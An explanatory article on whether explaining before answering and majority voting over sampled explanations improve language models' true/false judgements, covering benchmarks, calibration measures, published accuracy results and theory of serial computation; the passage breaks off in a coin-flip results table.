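# Explaining before answering and majority voting in language models' true/false judgements

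## True/false judgements, the two methods and the measures

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. People use these models to check claims, such as whether a date in an essay is right or whether two medicines are safe to take together. When a claim or question has exactly two possible answers (true or false, or yes or no), the model's answer is a truth judgement.

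A model can give its verdict straight away, or it can first write an explanation, which researchers call a chain of thought, and then give a verdict that depends on it. In a method called self-consistency, the model writes many explanations of the same question, each ending in a verdict, and a short program returns the most common verdict. Chain of thought and self-consistency both take more computing time than a direct answer, and a vote over 40 explanations takes roughly 40 times as much as a single explanation. Both methods might increase the share of verdicts that are right and bring the model's confidence closer to that share.

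Researchers disagree about where any improvement comes from. Writing an explanation may let the model do computation that does not fit into a single step. It may also bring up facts that a direct answer would miss, and the vote may average out errors in individual explanations. Or the model may favour a verdict from the start and write text that justifies it.

### How a model yields a verdict

The simplest way to get a verdict from a model is to compare the probabilities it gives to "True" and "False" as the next word after the claim. *Maieutic Prompting* (Jung, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) defines the verdict as the more probable of the two. Suppose a model gives "True" a probability of 0.52, "False" 0.13, and other openings, such as "It" or "This", the remaining 0.35. The verdict is true. Dividing 0.52 by the combined probability of "True" and "False", 0.65, gives a confidence of 80%.

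In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) turned open questions into truth judgements in the same way. They had a model propose an answer, then showed it the question and the proposed answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. They call the probability the model assigns to "True" P(True).

The alternative is to let the model write a reply and take the verdict from the text. Software picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, which can be adjusted with a setting called temperature. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and lower values give the likelier tokens more weight. At 0, the software always picks the likeliest next token, which is called greedy decoding. For one-word answers, the two approaches agree over many samples at temperature 1, where the model above would write "True" in 80%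 of its usable replies. Sampling is the only option when a company sells access to a model without revealing its probabilities.

### Four procedures

For a direct answer, the prompt can be the claim followed by "True or false? Reply with one word." Explain-then-answer needs an instruction such as "Explain your reasoning, then end with 'The answer is true' or 'The answer is false'." The fixed last sentence makes the verdict easy for a program to find. A reasoning model, which its developers trained to write a long explanation before answering, explains first without being told to. Answer-then-explain reverses the order, as in "Reply true or false, then explain why." In self-consistency, software submits the same explain-then-answer prompt many times at a temperature above 0 and counts the verdicts.

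Many experimenters use worked examples instead of instructions. They place several solved questions before the new one, and the model continues the pattern (few-shot prompting). Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, used this method to compare direct answers, explain-then-answer and answer-then-explain. Their results show that explanations can affect the verdict even in answer-then-explain, because those in the worked examples come before the verdict, although the one the model writes afterwards cannot change it.

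This effect was large for one model, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, on a set of artificial questions about who knows whom, which are open-ended rather than two-choice. The model scored 72.0% when the worked examples held only answers, 81.1% when each example had an explanation after its answer, and 86.9% when the explanation came first. It therefore gained about nine of the fifteen points even when it answered before writing an explanation. The three other models in the comparison moved by less than two points between direct answers and answer-then-explain, so the effect is not general. Still, answer-then-explain is a fairer control than direct answers with bare examples for testing how writing an explanation affects a verdict.

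Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the majority vote in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They sampled 40 explanations per question, at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7 depending on the model, and suggest that 5 or 10 capture most of the benefit. They also tried weighting each vote by the probability of the whole output, adjusted for its length. On school arithmetic problems, again with open answers, the weighted vote scored 74.1% and the plain count, which became the method, scored 74.4%. The scores were close because the model assigned its outputs similar probabilities.

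The argument for majority voting is that correct reasoning, however varied, tends to reach the same answer, while faulty reasoning is less likely to agree on one. This suits arithmetic, where a problem has many possible wrong answers. The argument is much weaker for true/false judgements, because there is only one wrong answer and every explanation that fails to reach the right verdict reaches that one.

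### The common formula

Dohan, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Language Model Cascades*, write explain-then-answer and self-consistency as two ways of approximating one sum:

P(A | Q) = Σ P(A | Q, E) × P(E | Q), summed over all explanations E

Here Q is the question and A is a verdict. The formula multiplies the probability of each explanation the model could write by the probability that A follows it, and adds up the products.

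Suppose a model could write only three explanations of some question. The most likely has probability 0.40 and always ends in yes. The second has probability 0.35 and always ends in no. The third has probability 0.25 and ends in no 80% of the time and yes 20% of the time. The total probability of yes is 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.45, and the total for no is 0.35 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.55. The most likely explanation therefore leads to yes, even though no is the more probable answer overall.

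Real models can write too many explanations for anyone to compute the sum. Explain-then-answer uses a single explanation instead. With sampling, 45% of users in the invented case would see yes and 55% would see no. With greedy decoding, the explanation is roughly the most probable one, and every user would see yes. Self-consistency samples many explanations, and the share that end in no approaches 55% as their number grows. The majority verdict is thus an estimate of which verdict is more likely under the sum. The estimate is rough for a question this close, since with 40 samples the share typically misses its true value by about 8 percentage points.

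The success rate on a question is the probability that one sampled explanation ends in the right verdict. The vote share is the fraction of sampled verdicts that agree with the majority, which is at least one half because there are only two possible answers. Someone who doesn't know the right answer can measure only the vote share. In the invented case, the success rate is 0.55 if no is right and 0.45 if yes is right, but the votes are the same either way.

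The formula's sum need not equal the probability that the model gives to "True" in a direct answer, even though the formula has the form of the law of total probability. The direct answer comes from a different prompt, with the verdict in a different place, and nothing in a model's training forces the two probabilities to be equal. If they were always equal, explaining first could not shift the model's overall preference on any question.

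In answer-then-explain, the verdict comes first, so the product becomes P(A | Q) × P(E | Q, A). The probabilities of all the explanations that could follow a given verdict add up to 1, so summing over them leaves P(A | Q) unchanged.

An explanation does not fully determine its verdict either. Jung and colleagues read GPT-3's output on 100 commonsense questions and found that a considerable number of explanations did not lead logically to the answers that followed them. The factor P(A | Q, E) can therefore be far from both 0 and 1, and some of the randomness in a verdict arises after the explanation is complete.

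### The Albany question

Wang and colleagues report a case in which a model's most probable explanation and its sampled explanations led to different answers. They asked PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, "Is Albany, Georgia the most populous US Albany?" Under greedy decoding, PaLM wrote that Albany, Georgia is the most populous US Albany and answered yes. This explanation only repeats the claim. One sampled explanation named Albany, New York, as the most populous and answered no. Another gave populations of about 88,000 for the city in Georgia and about 95,000 for the one in New York, and also answered no.

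The correct answer is no. Only one of the two sampled explanations contains any figures, and Wang and colleagues concede that both figures are inexact. The figures still put the two cities in the right order, which is all the verdict requires. A correct verdict is therefore poor evidence that the details before it are accurate.

This case gives some support to each account of the gains. The greedy text reads like a justification of a verdict that PaLM already favoured, while the text with the population figures states two facts and then compares them. In a second example from the same paper, PaLM stated the facts correctly but drew the wrong inference. Asked whether Prozac could treat the Great Depression, PaLM under greedy decoding wrote that the Great Depression was an economic depression and that Prozac is a drug for depression, and then concluded yes. Two sampled explanations concluded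 no, one because the Great Depression is not a disease and the other because it is a time period. Wang and colleagues chose both examples to illustrate repairs, so the examples show that sampling can correct a greedy error but not how often it introduces one.

### Five test sets

Both of those questions come from StrategyQA, one of five collections used repeatedly in research on two-answer questions. *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (Geva, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) introduced it as a set of yes/no questions that do not state the steps needed to answer them. Answering the question in the title, for instance, requires comparing dates that the question does not mention. Experts checked 100 of the answers and agreed with 94.

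BoolQ consists of questions that people typed into Google's search engine. *BoolQ* (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019) paired each question with a Wikipedia passage that contains the answer. Wang and colleagues left the passage out, so models had to answer from memory, and the resulting scores are not comparable with scores from models that were given the passage. Clark and colleagues also carefully answered 110 of the questions and found that the recorded answers matched theirs in 90% of cases. A flawless model would therefore lose about ten points because of doubtful or mistaken labels.

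*CommonsenseQA 2.0* (Talmor, Yoran and colleagues, 2022) collected yes/no questions through a game whose players earned points for questions that a model got wrong. People answer 94.1% of the questions correctly. *COM2SENSE* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2021) presents a dataset of paired claims that are worded almost alike but have opposite correct verdicts. One pair states that a mop is better than a broom for cleaning up dropped milk, which is true, and for cleaning up dropped cereal, which is false.

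CREAK (Onoe, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tests models on claims that combine knowledge of a particular person or thing with common sense, such as whether Harry Potter could teach broomstick flying. It comes with a small extra set of contrasting claims. Onoe and colleagues report 200 of these, while *Don't Let It Hallucinate* (2025) lists 500, so scores on the "contrast set" in different papers may not refer to the same claims.

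| Test set | Size | Share "true" or "yes" | Score from always giving the commoner answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 2,780 questions | 46.1% (test part) | 53.9% |
| BoolQ | about 16,000 questions | 62.3% (training part) | 62.3% |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | 14,343 questions | 49.3% | 50.7% |
| Com2Sense | 3,985 pairs of claims | 50% | 50% |
| CREAK, without the contrast set | 12,918 claims | 50.2% | 50.2% |

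StrategyQA, CommonsenseQA 2.0 and Com2Sense were all collected using models to filter out easy questions or reward hard ones, so scores on them probably understate how often a model is right about the claims people ordinarily ask about. Onoe and colleagues avoided such filtering for CREAK.

### Measures of being right

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right. It means little until one compares it with the score from always giving the more common answer, which takes no knowledge. An accuracy of 65% would be a modest achievement on CREAK and almost none on BoolQ, where always answering "yes" would score about 62%.

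Accuracy also combines two kinds of error, which can be measured separately as the share of true claims that the model calls false and the share of false claims that it calls true. The program that always prints "yes" has an error rate of 0% on true claims and 100% on false ones. If explaining first made a model more sceptical of all claims, it might accept fewer false claims but reject more true ones. If the two error rates changed by the same amount, accuracy on a balanced test set would hardly move, but someone using the model to catch false claims would notice a large change.

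For paired claims, Singh and colleagues add pairwise accuracy, which counts a pair as correct only if both verdicts are right. Random guessing scores 25%. A model that gives the same verdict to both members of every pair scores 50% on ordinary accuracy and 0% on pairwise accuracy. BERT-base, a small older model that they trained on the task, came close to this, scoring 51.8% on ordinary accuracy and 12.9% on pairwise accuracy.

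### Measures of confidence

A model's confidence in a verdict can come from the probabilities of "True" and "False", from a percentage the model writes out, or from the vote share. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often the model is right. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give the example of 100 predictions, each made with confidence 0.8. If the model is well calibrated, about 80 of them should be correct.

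The usual summary is the expected calibration error. One sorts the verdicts into groups with similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the group's share of all verdicts. In symbols, with n verdicts in total and n_m of them in group m:

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × | accuracy of group m − average confidence of group m |, summed over all groups

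Take ten invented verdicts, eight of them right:

| Confidence | Verdicts | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 0.20 | 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.08 |
| 75% | 4 | 4 | 100% | 0.25 | 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10 |
| 55% | 2 | 1 | 50% | 0.05 | 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 |

The expected calibration error is 0.08 + 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.19. Average confidence over the ten verdicts is 79% and accuracy is 80%, so comparing only these two overall figures would suggest almost perfect calibration. Grouping the verdicts shows that the model's confidence is too high for some and too low for others.

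The result depends on how the verdicts are grouped. With all ten in a single group, the error would be 0.01. Guo and colleagues divide the confidence scale into intervals of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten groups with equal numbers of predictions. Small groups also produce gaps by chance. For example, a model with a 75% chance of being correct on each verdict it gives with 75% confidence will still get four out of four correct about 32% of the time. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) prefers the name "estimated" calibration error because every published value is an estimate from a finite sample.

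*Estimating Expected Calibration Errors* (2021) describes two ways to group verdicts on two-answer questions. One is by the probability of "true", as in *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014), and the other is by confidence in whichever verdict the model gave. Grouping by confidence in the verdict can hide a lean towards one answer. Suppose a model gives 20 verdicts, all at 80% confidence, and is right on six of its ten "true" verdicts and all ten of its "false" verdicts. Grouped by confidence, 16 of 20 are right, so the calibration error is 0. Grouped by the probability of "true", the claims at 80% turn out to be true 60% of the time and the claims at 20% are never true, so the error is 0.20.

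The Brier score is calculated without grouping the verdicts. It is the average squared difference between the confidence in each verdict and the outcome, which is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Lower is better, and a model that always gives 50% confidence scores 0.25. The ten verdicts in the table score about 0.167. More than half of that comes from the one wrong verdict at 95% confidence, because squaring gives confident mistakes much more weight.

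AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The table gives 8 × 2 = 16 pairs of a right and a wrong verdict. Counting 1 for each pair in which the right verdict has higher confidence and half for each tie gives a total of 9, so the AUROC is 9/16, or about 0.56.

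As Kadavath and colleagues point out, AUROC does not measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the confidences. Expected calibration error does not measure how well the confidences separate correct verdicts from incorrect ones. If the model had given all ten verdicts 80% confidence, its expected calibration error would drop from 0.19 to 0 and its Brier score would improve slightly, to 0.16. But its AUROC would be 0.5, and a user could no longer tell from the confidence which verdicts to check.

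## How much each method raises accuracy

The best-known accuracy figures for explaining and voting date from 2022. The models are long out of date, but some of the experiments compared a direct answer, a single explanation and a majority vote on the same two-answer questions, so they show which step raised accuracy.

### One explanation against forty

Wang and colleagues compared the accuracy of the verdict from one greedily decoded explanation with that of the majority verdict from 40 sampled explanations. They averaged the majority vote's accuracy over ten repetitions, which had a standard deviation of half a point or less. On StrategyQA, voting raised every model's accuracy, though the gains varied widely.

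| Model | One greedy explanation | Vote over 40 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL2-20B | 53.3% | 54.9% | +1.6 |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-001) | 56.7% | 61.7% | +5.0 |
| LaMDA-137B | 65.4% | 67.8% | +2.4 |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 73.4% | 79.8% | +6.4 |
| PaLM-540B | 75.3% | 81.6% | +6.3 |

The number at the end of a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. UL2, the smallest, stayed close to 53.9%, the score a model would get by always answering "no" on StrategyQA's test set. Larger models mostly gained more, but neither size nor starting accuracy predicts the gains well. LaMDA started almost nine points above the older version of GPT-3 and gained about half as much.

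### Separating the two gains

The gain from explaining is the change in accuracy from a direct answer to an answer after one explanation, and the gain from voting is the further change from one explanation to a majority vote over several. Wang and colleagues measured both with PaLM on BoolQ, without its Wikipedia passages, and on RTE, where the model judges whether a sentence follows from a short text. Jung and colleagues measured both with text-davinci-001, another version of GPT-3, using the same six worked examples for every method and 20 sampled explanations for the vote.

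| Test set | Model | Direct | One explanation | Vote | Gain from explaining | Gain from voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | PaLM-540B | 71.3% | 74.2% | 78.4% | +2.9 | +4.2 |
| RTE | PaLM-540B | 84.8% | 79.1% | 86.3% | −5.7 | +7.2 |
| Com2Sense | GPT-3 | 58.1% | 61.6% | 61.4% | +3.5 | −0.2 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | GPT-3 | 54.1% | 59.6% | 60.8% | +5.5 | +1.2 |
| CREAK | GPT-3 | 60.3% | 64.8% | 70.5% | +4.5 | +5.7 |
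| CREAK, contrast set | GPT-3 | 55.2% | 59.4% | 64.8% | +4.2 | +5.4 |

A larger gain from explaining does not always come with a larger gain from voting. On CommonsenseQA 2.0, nearly all of the improvement came from explaining, while on CREAK voting contributed slightly more than half. On RTE, unusually, a single explanation lowered PaLM's accuracy by 5.7 points, but voting more than made up the loss, for a net gain of 1.5 points over direct answers. Comparing only direct answers with votes would miss both effects. Any account of the gains has to fit the RTE results as well as those on Com2Sense, where voting added nothing.

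None of these scores is high. GPT-3's best result on CommonsenseQA 2.0 was about ten points above the 50.7% that comes from always giving the more common answer, while people score 94.1%. On CREAK, GPT-3 scored 70.5%, but the same model reached 85.2% with Jung and colleagues' own method, which checks many explanations against one another.

Explaining did not help every model of that period. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that made the method popular, reports gains for three large models on every test set, except for GPT-3 on StrategyQA and on a multiple-choice set. It also reports that explaining lowered accuracy for most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Small models often gave no usable final answer because they repeated themselves or their reasoning never reached one.

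### How large a difference has to be

A test set is a sample of the questions that someone might have asked, so part of any difference between two scores is luck. If a model's true accuracy is p and the test has n items, the standard error of its score is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

On a Com2Sense development set of 402 items, Jung and colleagues found that majority voting scored 3.3 percentage points higher than answering directly. At an accuracy of about 60%, the standard error of each score is √(0.24 / 402), or 2.4 points. If the two scores came from separate sets of 402 claims, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.5 points, so a rise of this size could easily be chance.

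But both methods judged the same claims, and a paired test makes use of this by counting only the claims that one method got right and the other got wrong. If the methods were equally accurate, each would have an even chance of being the one that got any such claim right.

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) gives such counts for multiple-choice questions from the American law school admission test. On 1,037 questions, a vote over five samples corrected 14 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's first answers and made 3 correct ones wrong. If voting were equally likely to help or hurt, a split at least this uneven would occur only 1.3% of the time, so the improvement is probably real, though it is only about one percentage point. On a shorter test of 77 questions, voting raised Claude Opus 4 from 93.5% to 96.1%. This larger rise comes from just two questions, and two changes would go in the same direction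 half the time by chance.

The rise on Com2Sense is about 13 more correct verdicts out of 402. If voting corrected 19 wrong direct answers and changed 6 right ones to wrong, the gain would be fairly convincing, because 25 coin flips would split at least that unevenly only about 1.5% of the time. If it corrected 57 and made 44 wrong, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 23% of the time. The net gain is 13 in both cases, so the two accuracies alone don't show whether voting helped.

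The 402 items may also be pairs of claims. No whole number of correct verdicts out of 402 rounds to 58.1% or 61.6%, whereas 467, 495 and 494 out of 804 give all three published scores. With 804 claims, the standard error would be 1.7 points, and one explanation and the vote would differ by a single claim. A paired test would still be needed to judge whether a rise of 3.3 points is more than chance.

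The other two sets, CommonsenseQA 2.0 (2,544 questions) and CREAK (1,371 claims), are larger. On CREAK, the gains from explaining and from voting are each more than twice the standard error of the difference, even when that error is calculated without pairing the two methods' answers to each claim. On CommonsenseQA 2.0, the gain from explaining is about four times its standard error, but the 1.2-point gain from voting is smaller than its standard error.

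These calculations cover only the variation that comes from the choice of questions, but accuracy also varies with the prompt. Jung and colleagues tried three sets of worked examples on Com2Sense, and five orders of the same examples. They found that accuracy varied much less with a vote than with a direct answer or one explanation. On an artificial task about coin flips, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* reports accuracies from 71.4% to 99.6% depending on who wrote the example explanations.

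The words used for the two answers can change the apparent gain. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) tested the older GPT-3.5 on arithmetic problems recast as two-answer questions. When the prompt asked for "True or False", telling the model to solve the problem before answering raised accuracy from 75.7% to 80.3%. When it asked for "Yes or No", the same instruction raised accuracy from 49.0% to 80.0%. Accuracy with the instruction was almost equal, so the gains of about 5 and 31 points differ almost entirely because the model did much worse on "Yes or No" without it. A large gain from explaining may therefore reflect a poor direct prompt more than the value of the explanation.

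### What the extra samples cost

A vote over 40 explanations takes about 40 times as much computation as a single explanation, so comparing the two also compares computing budgets. It is fair to ask how much other methods would raise accuracy with the same computation.

Taking a majority vote over repeated direct answers would raise accuracy by almost nothing. As the number of sampled one-word verdicts grows, their majority approaches the verdict to which the model gives the higher probability, and greedy decoding returns that verdict in one attempt. Varying the prompt helps more. Wang and colleagues shuffled the worked examples into 40 different orders, had LaMDA write one greedy explanation for each order, and took a majority vote. On a multiple-choice science test, a single explanation scored 55.1%, the vote over shuffled prompts 57.0% and self-consistency 59.8%. Shuffling the prompts,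 which also ran the model 40 times, thus achieved about two points of self-consistency's 4.7-point gain. On school arithmetic with open answers, shuffling the prompts raised accuracy by 2.1 points and self-consistency raised it by 10.6.

Jung and colleagues compared self-consistency on two-answer questions with generated knowledge prompting, in which the model first writes statements of relevant knowledge and then uses them to answer. Both methods used 20 samples. Generated knowledge scored 75.4% on CREAK, against 70.5% for self-consistency, while the two were within about a point of each other on Com2Sense and CommonsenseQA 2.0. Voting over explanations did better than a single explanation on CREAK, but this does not show that voting is the best use of 20 samples.

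The gain a paper reports from voting also depends on its baseline. Wang and colleagues compared the vote with a greedy explanation, which can be better than a typical sampled one. On a multiple-choice arithmetic set, UL2 scored 23.6% with a greedy explanation, 19.7% with one sampled explanation and 26.9% with a vote over 40 sampled explanations. Voting therefore gained 3.3 points over the greedy explanation and 7.2 over the single sampled one.

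Explaining once also takes more computation than answering directly, although the increase is harder to state as a single multiple. In one example from *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the model Qwen3-235B answered a BoolQ question correctly with the single word "no". When told to think step by step, it wrote 124 words and gave the same answer.

### Explaining first in newer models

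Lei and colleagues provide the most direct update on the effect of explaining before answering. They tested six models that let users switch a thinking mode on or off, and published a full breakdown for three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. In the direct condition, thinking mode was off and the prompt asked for an answer without reasoning. At least 99.9% of the replies to the two yes/no sets in this condition contained only an answer. In the second condition, thinking mode stayed off but the prompt said to think step by step, and in the third, thinking mode was on. Each model answered every question once, at temperature 0.

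| Test set | Model | Direct | Step by step | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | Qwen3-4B | 66.4% | 70.3% | 72.2% |
| StrategyQA | Qwen3-32B | 72.1% | 75.7% | 81.5% |
| StrategyQA | Qwen3-235B | 74.4% | 78.9% | 83.3% |
| BoolQ | Qwen3-4B | 86.1% | 85.6% | 87.4% |
| BoolQ | Qwen3-32B | 89.7% | 89.1% | 89.2% |
| BoolQ | Qwen3-235B | 90.7% | 87.3% | 89.2% |

On StrategyQA, explaining still helps, and the thinking mode helps more than the step-by-step instruction. Qwen3-235B gained 8.9 points from the thinking mode, which is about four times the standard error of the difference on the test's 687 questions. The 4.5-point gain from the step-by-step instruction is only about twice the standard error.

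On BoolQ, by contrast, neither form of explaining helped the two smaller models much, and Qwen3-235B, which answered a sample of 1,000 questions, lost 3.4 points when it reasoned step by step. Scores this high for a 4-billion-parameter model suggest that the prompts included the Wikipedia passage, in which case the model needed to find the answer rather than remember it. The scores are also close to the limit set by the labels, since Clark and colleagues agreed with only about 90% of the recorded answers. Some of the lost points may come from questions where a model reasoned to a defensible answer that differs from the label.

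The step-by-step column somewhat understates the effect of explaining, because the models sometimes skipped the explanation they were instructed to give. Qwen3-32B skipped it on 38% of BoolQ questions but only 6% of StrategyQA questions.

Lei and colleagues also turned multiple-choice exam questions into truth judgements by showing the model a proposed answer and asking whether it was right. Thinking raised Qwen3-4B from 69.1% to 80.0% and Qwen3-32B from 80.6% to 84.6%. For the smaller model the overall figure hides a large shift between the two kinds of error:

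| Qwen3-4B | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 52.9% | 85.2% |
| Thinking on | 82.4% | 77.6% |

When Qwen3-4B answered without explaining first, it was strongly biased towards "no". Thinking removed that bias, so the model accepted far more right answers but also more wrong ones, which made it slightly worse for someone who only wants to catch wrong answers. Qwen3-32B had no such bias. Its whole gain from thinking came from accepting more right answers, and its accuracy on wrong answers barely changed.

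The gains were much larger on questions with numerical answers. Thinking raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on these from 60.4% to 82.0% and Qwen3-32B's from 69.6% to 81.2%. The models only had to say whether a proposed number was correct, so an explanation can help even when there are just two possible answers.

When checking claims against a source document, whether explaining first helps a small model seems to depend on training. In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model to write a short rationale and then a verdict. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on each of the two verdicts, was 78.1%, but only 57.5% when they removed the reasoning step. Guessing would score 50%. Without this training, the base model, Gemma3-1B, was less accurate when prompted to explain first than when it answered directly. This agrees with the older finding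 that prompting small models to explain tends to lower their accuracy.

Thinking can also fail to help a larger model on two-answer questions even when it helps that model on other kinds of question. *Hob-VL* (2026) tests yes/no reasoning about images, with each question in a symbolic form and in ordinary language. With thinking disabled or at a minimum, all the models scored between 48.5% and 50.6%, no better than guessing. Thinking raised GLM's accuracy from 48.6% to 63.5% on the symbolic questions, but only from 50.4% to 51.2% on the ordinary-language ones. It also raised GLM's accuracy from 35.0% to 72.1% on ordinary-language questions that asked for an item from a list, so the ordinary wording alone does not explain the small gain on yes/no questions.

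### Voting in newer models

Newer evidence suggests that voting raises accuracy less than it did in 2022, but this evidence comes mainly from open and multiple-choice questions, so it bears on true/false judgements only indirectly. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on HotpotQA, a set of mostly open questions that require facts from several documents. Going from one explanation to 20 raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points and used roughly 20 times as many tokens. Wang and colleagues had found that voting raised PaLM's accuracy on HotpotQA by 4.9 points, from 28.9% to 33.8%, but they scored answers more strictly, accepting only exact matches.

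Loo's test had 250 questions, so a difference of 0.4 points is one question. A second model read the sampled explanations and picked the most consistent answer, rather than taking a plain majority vote, and another model graded the result. The study is good evidence that 20 samples brought no large gain, but it is too imprecise to show whether there was a small one.

The same caution applies to Loo's claim that extra samples can reduce accuracy. On a set of mathematics problems, Flash-Lite improved up to about 10 samples and declined slightly beyond 15. Loo attributes the decline to occasional bad explanations that skew the aggregated answer. That is possible, but a difference of a few questions could produce the same curve. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro had little room to improve on these problems. Its accuracy rose from 98% with one sample to 99.2% with three and 99.6% with 15, so most of the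 gain came from the first two extra samples.

Voting adds less when a model is already accurate or keeps giving the same wrong answer. On the 1,037 law school questions, *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* found that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same answer in all five samples 93.7% of the time. When leading models were wrong, they usually gave the same wrong answer all five times, so voting could not correct it. Voting corrected 18 of GPT-5's first answers and made none wrong, which raised its accuracy by less than two percentage points and took five times the computing.

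Voting can lower accuracy even when a model's accuracy is already low. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on difficult multiple-choice science questions and compared a single sample with a majority vote over 64. Voting lowered expected accuracy on most questions, because the models' most likely answer was wrong and more samples made that answer more likely to win the vote.

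## The view that explaining is extra computation

On this view, a model that explains before answering works out its verdict as it writes, and it could not do the same computation in the single step that produces a direct answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* proposes that splitting a problem into intermediate steps lets a model spend more computation on problems that need more steps.

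### Why a written step adds computation

Most current language models are transformers, networks that pass a text through a fixed number of layers to choose the next token. Each layer works on all the tokens at the same time. It can use what earlier layers computed for the current token and the tokens before it, but not what later layers compute. If each step of a calculation depends on the one before, the number of layers limits how many steps the model can do before it chooses the next token.

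A model can get around this limit by writing a token. Once it has written "tails", the word is part of the text and can be processed by every layer, starting from the first. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, describe this as the only route from later layers back to earlier ones. A long enough chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text.

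They also estimated how long a chain fits between one token and the next in Google's Gemma 3 models, counting simple operations such as additions and multiplications. In the model with 27 billion parameters, reading a text of T tokens, the longest chain has at most

11,322 + 20 × log₂ T

operations. A text of 1,024 tokens allows 11,522, and doubling its length adds only 20. A longer prompt thus gives the model much more parallel work but hardly any more serial work, whereas an explanation of 100 tokens can join about 100 such chains end to end. The formula gives an upper bound, and what a trained model actually does in one step may be far shorter.

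### What the theorems prove

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, asked which yes/no problems a transformer can solve if it may write a limited number of tokens before answering. That limit can grow with the input length, n.

| Tokens written before the answer | Problems a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only ones that circuits of a fixed depth can solve |
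| About log n | Perhaps slightly more, but not whether a path joins two points in a network of one-way links |
| Proportional to n | Everything a finite-state machine can solve, and possibly more |
| A fixed power of n | Exactly those a computer can solve in a time that grows as a power of n |

A finite-state machine reads its input one symbol at a time and stores only its current state, which is one of a fixed set. A transformer without intermediate tokens cannot simulate every such machine.

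The limits on direct answers depend on standard conjectures in complexity theory. The positive results assume a slightly modified network and an idealised form of attention, the operation that combines information from different tokens. These results show that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them. All the results describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so they don't prove that a model can't directly answer a particular 20-word question.

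In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove that a transformer can imitate a circuit of T simple logic gates (AND, OR and NOT) by writing about T tokens, each the output of one gate. At each step, the transformer looks up the values that the next gate needs, computes the gate's output and writes it as a token, which feeds the result back into the first layer.

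They also prove that very short explanations add little. A ten-token explanation in which each token is 0 or 1 has only 1,024 possible versions, and a wide enough network could examine them all in parallel without writing any.

To test the theory, Li and colleagues trained small transformers to follow five objects through a long series of rearrangements, a task with five possible answers. The models learned the task when they wrote out the steps, but otherwise their accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, which is chance. Written steps also give a model more to learn from during training, so the researchers added a control in which the model had to predict the same intermediate results but could not read them back. Reading the results back matters in itself, because the control always did worse than writing the steps on tasks that are hard to do in parallel. The difference was greatest in networks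 with few layers.

### Tracking one coin

The best-known two-answer test of this view is to determine whether a coin that starts heads up is still heads up after several people have each either flipped it or left it alone. For example, Robyn, Peggy and Grant might flip the coin while Vanessa does not.

| Person | Flips the coin? | Coin afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Robyn | Yes | Tails |
| Peggy | Yes | Heads |
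| Grant | Yes | Tails |
| Vanessa | No | Tails |

The verdict is no. Only one bit of information, heads or tails, has to pass from each row to the next. If we write heads as 0 and tails as 1, and a flip as 1 and no flip as 0, the rule is

new state = (old state + flip) mod 2

where "mod 2" means the remainder after dividing by 2. A model that writes down each state needs only the last state and the next person's action at every step. A direct answer has to combine all four actions at once, and partial work is worthless. If each person flips at random, someone who knows three of the four actions still has only an even chance of being right.

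*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* introduced the task and tested LaMDA-137B with two people instead of four. The model scored 49.0%, about chance, when it answered directly and 99.6% when it explained first. In one control, it wrote a row of dots before its verdict and scored 50.7%. In another, it gave its verdict before explaining and scored 50.2%.

Li and colleagues' theory explains why the dots failed. The row of dots is the same whether the coin shows heads or tails, so writing the dots passes no intermediate result back to the bottom layer. Dots do add parallel computation, which might help other models on other tasks.

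Wang and colleagues used worked examples with two people and then asked about four, which makes the task harder. Their scores for one greedy explanation and for a majority vote over 40 samples were:

| Model | One explanation | Vote over 40 |
|---|---|---|
| UL2-20B | 50.4% | 50.5% |
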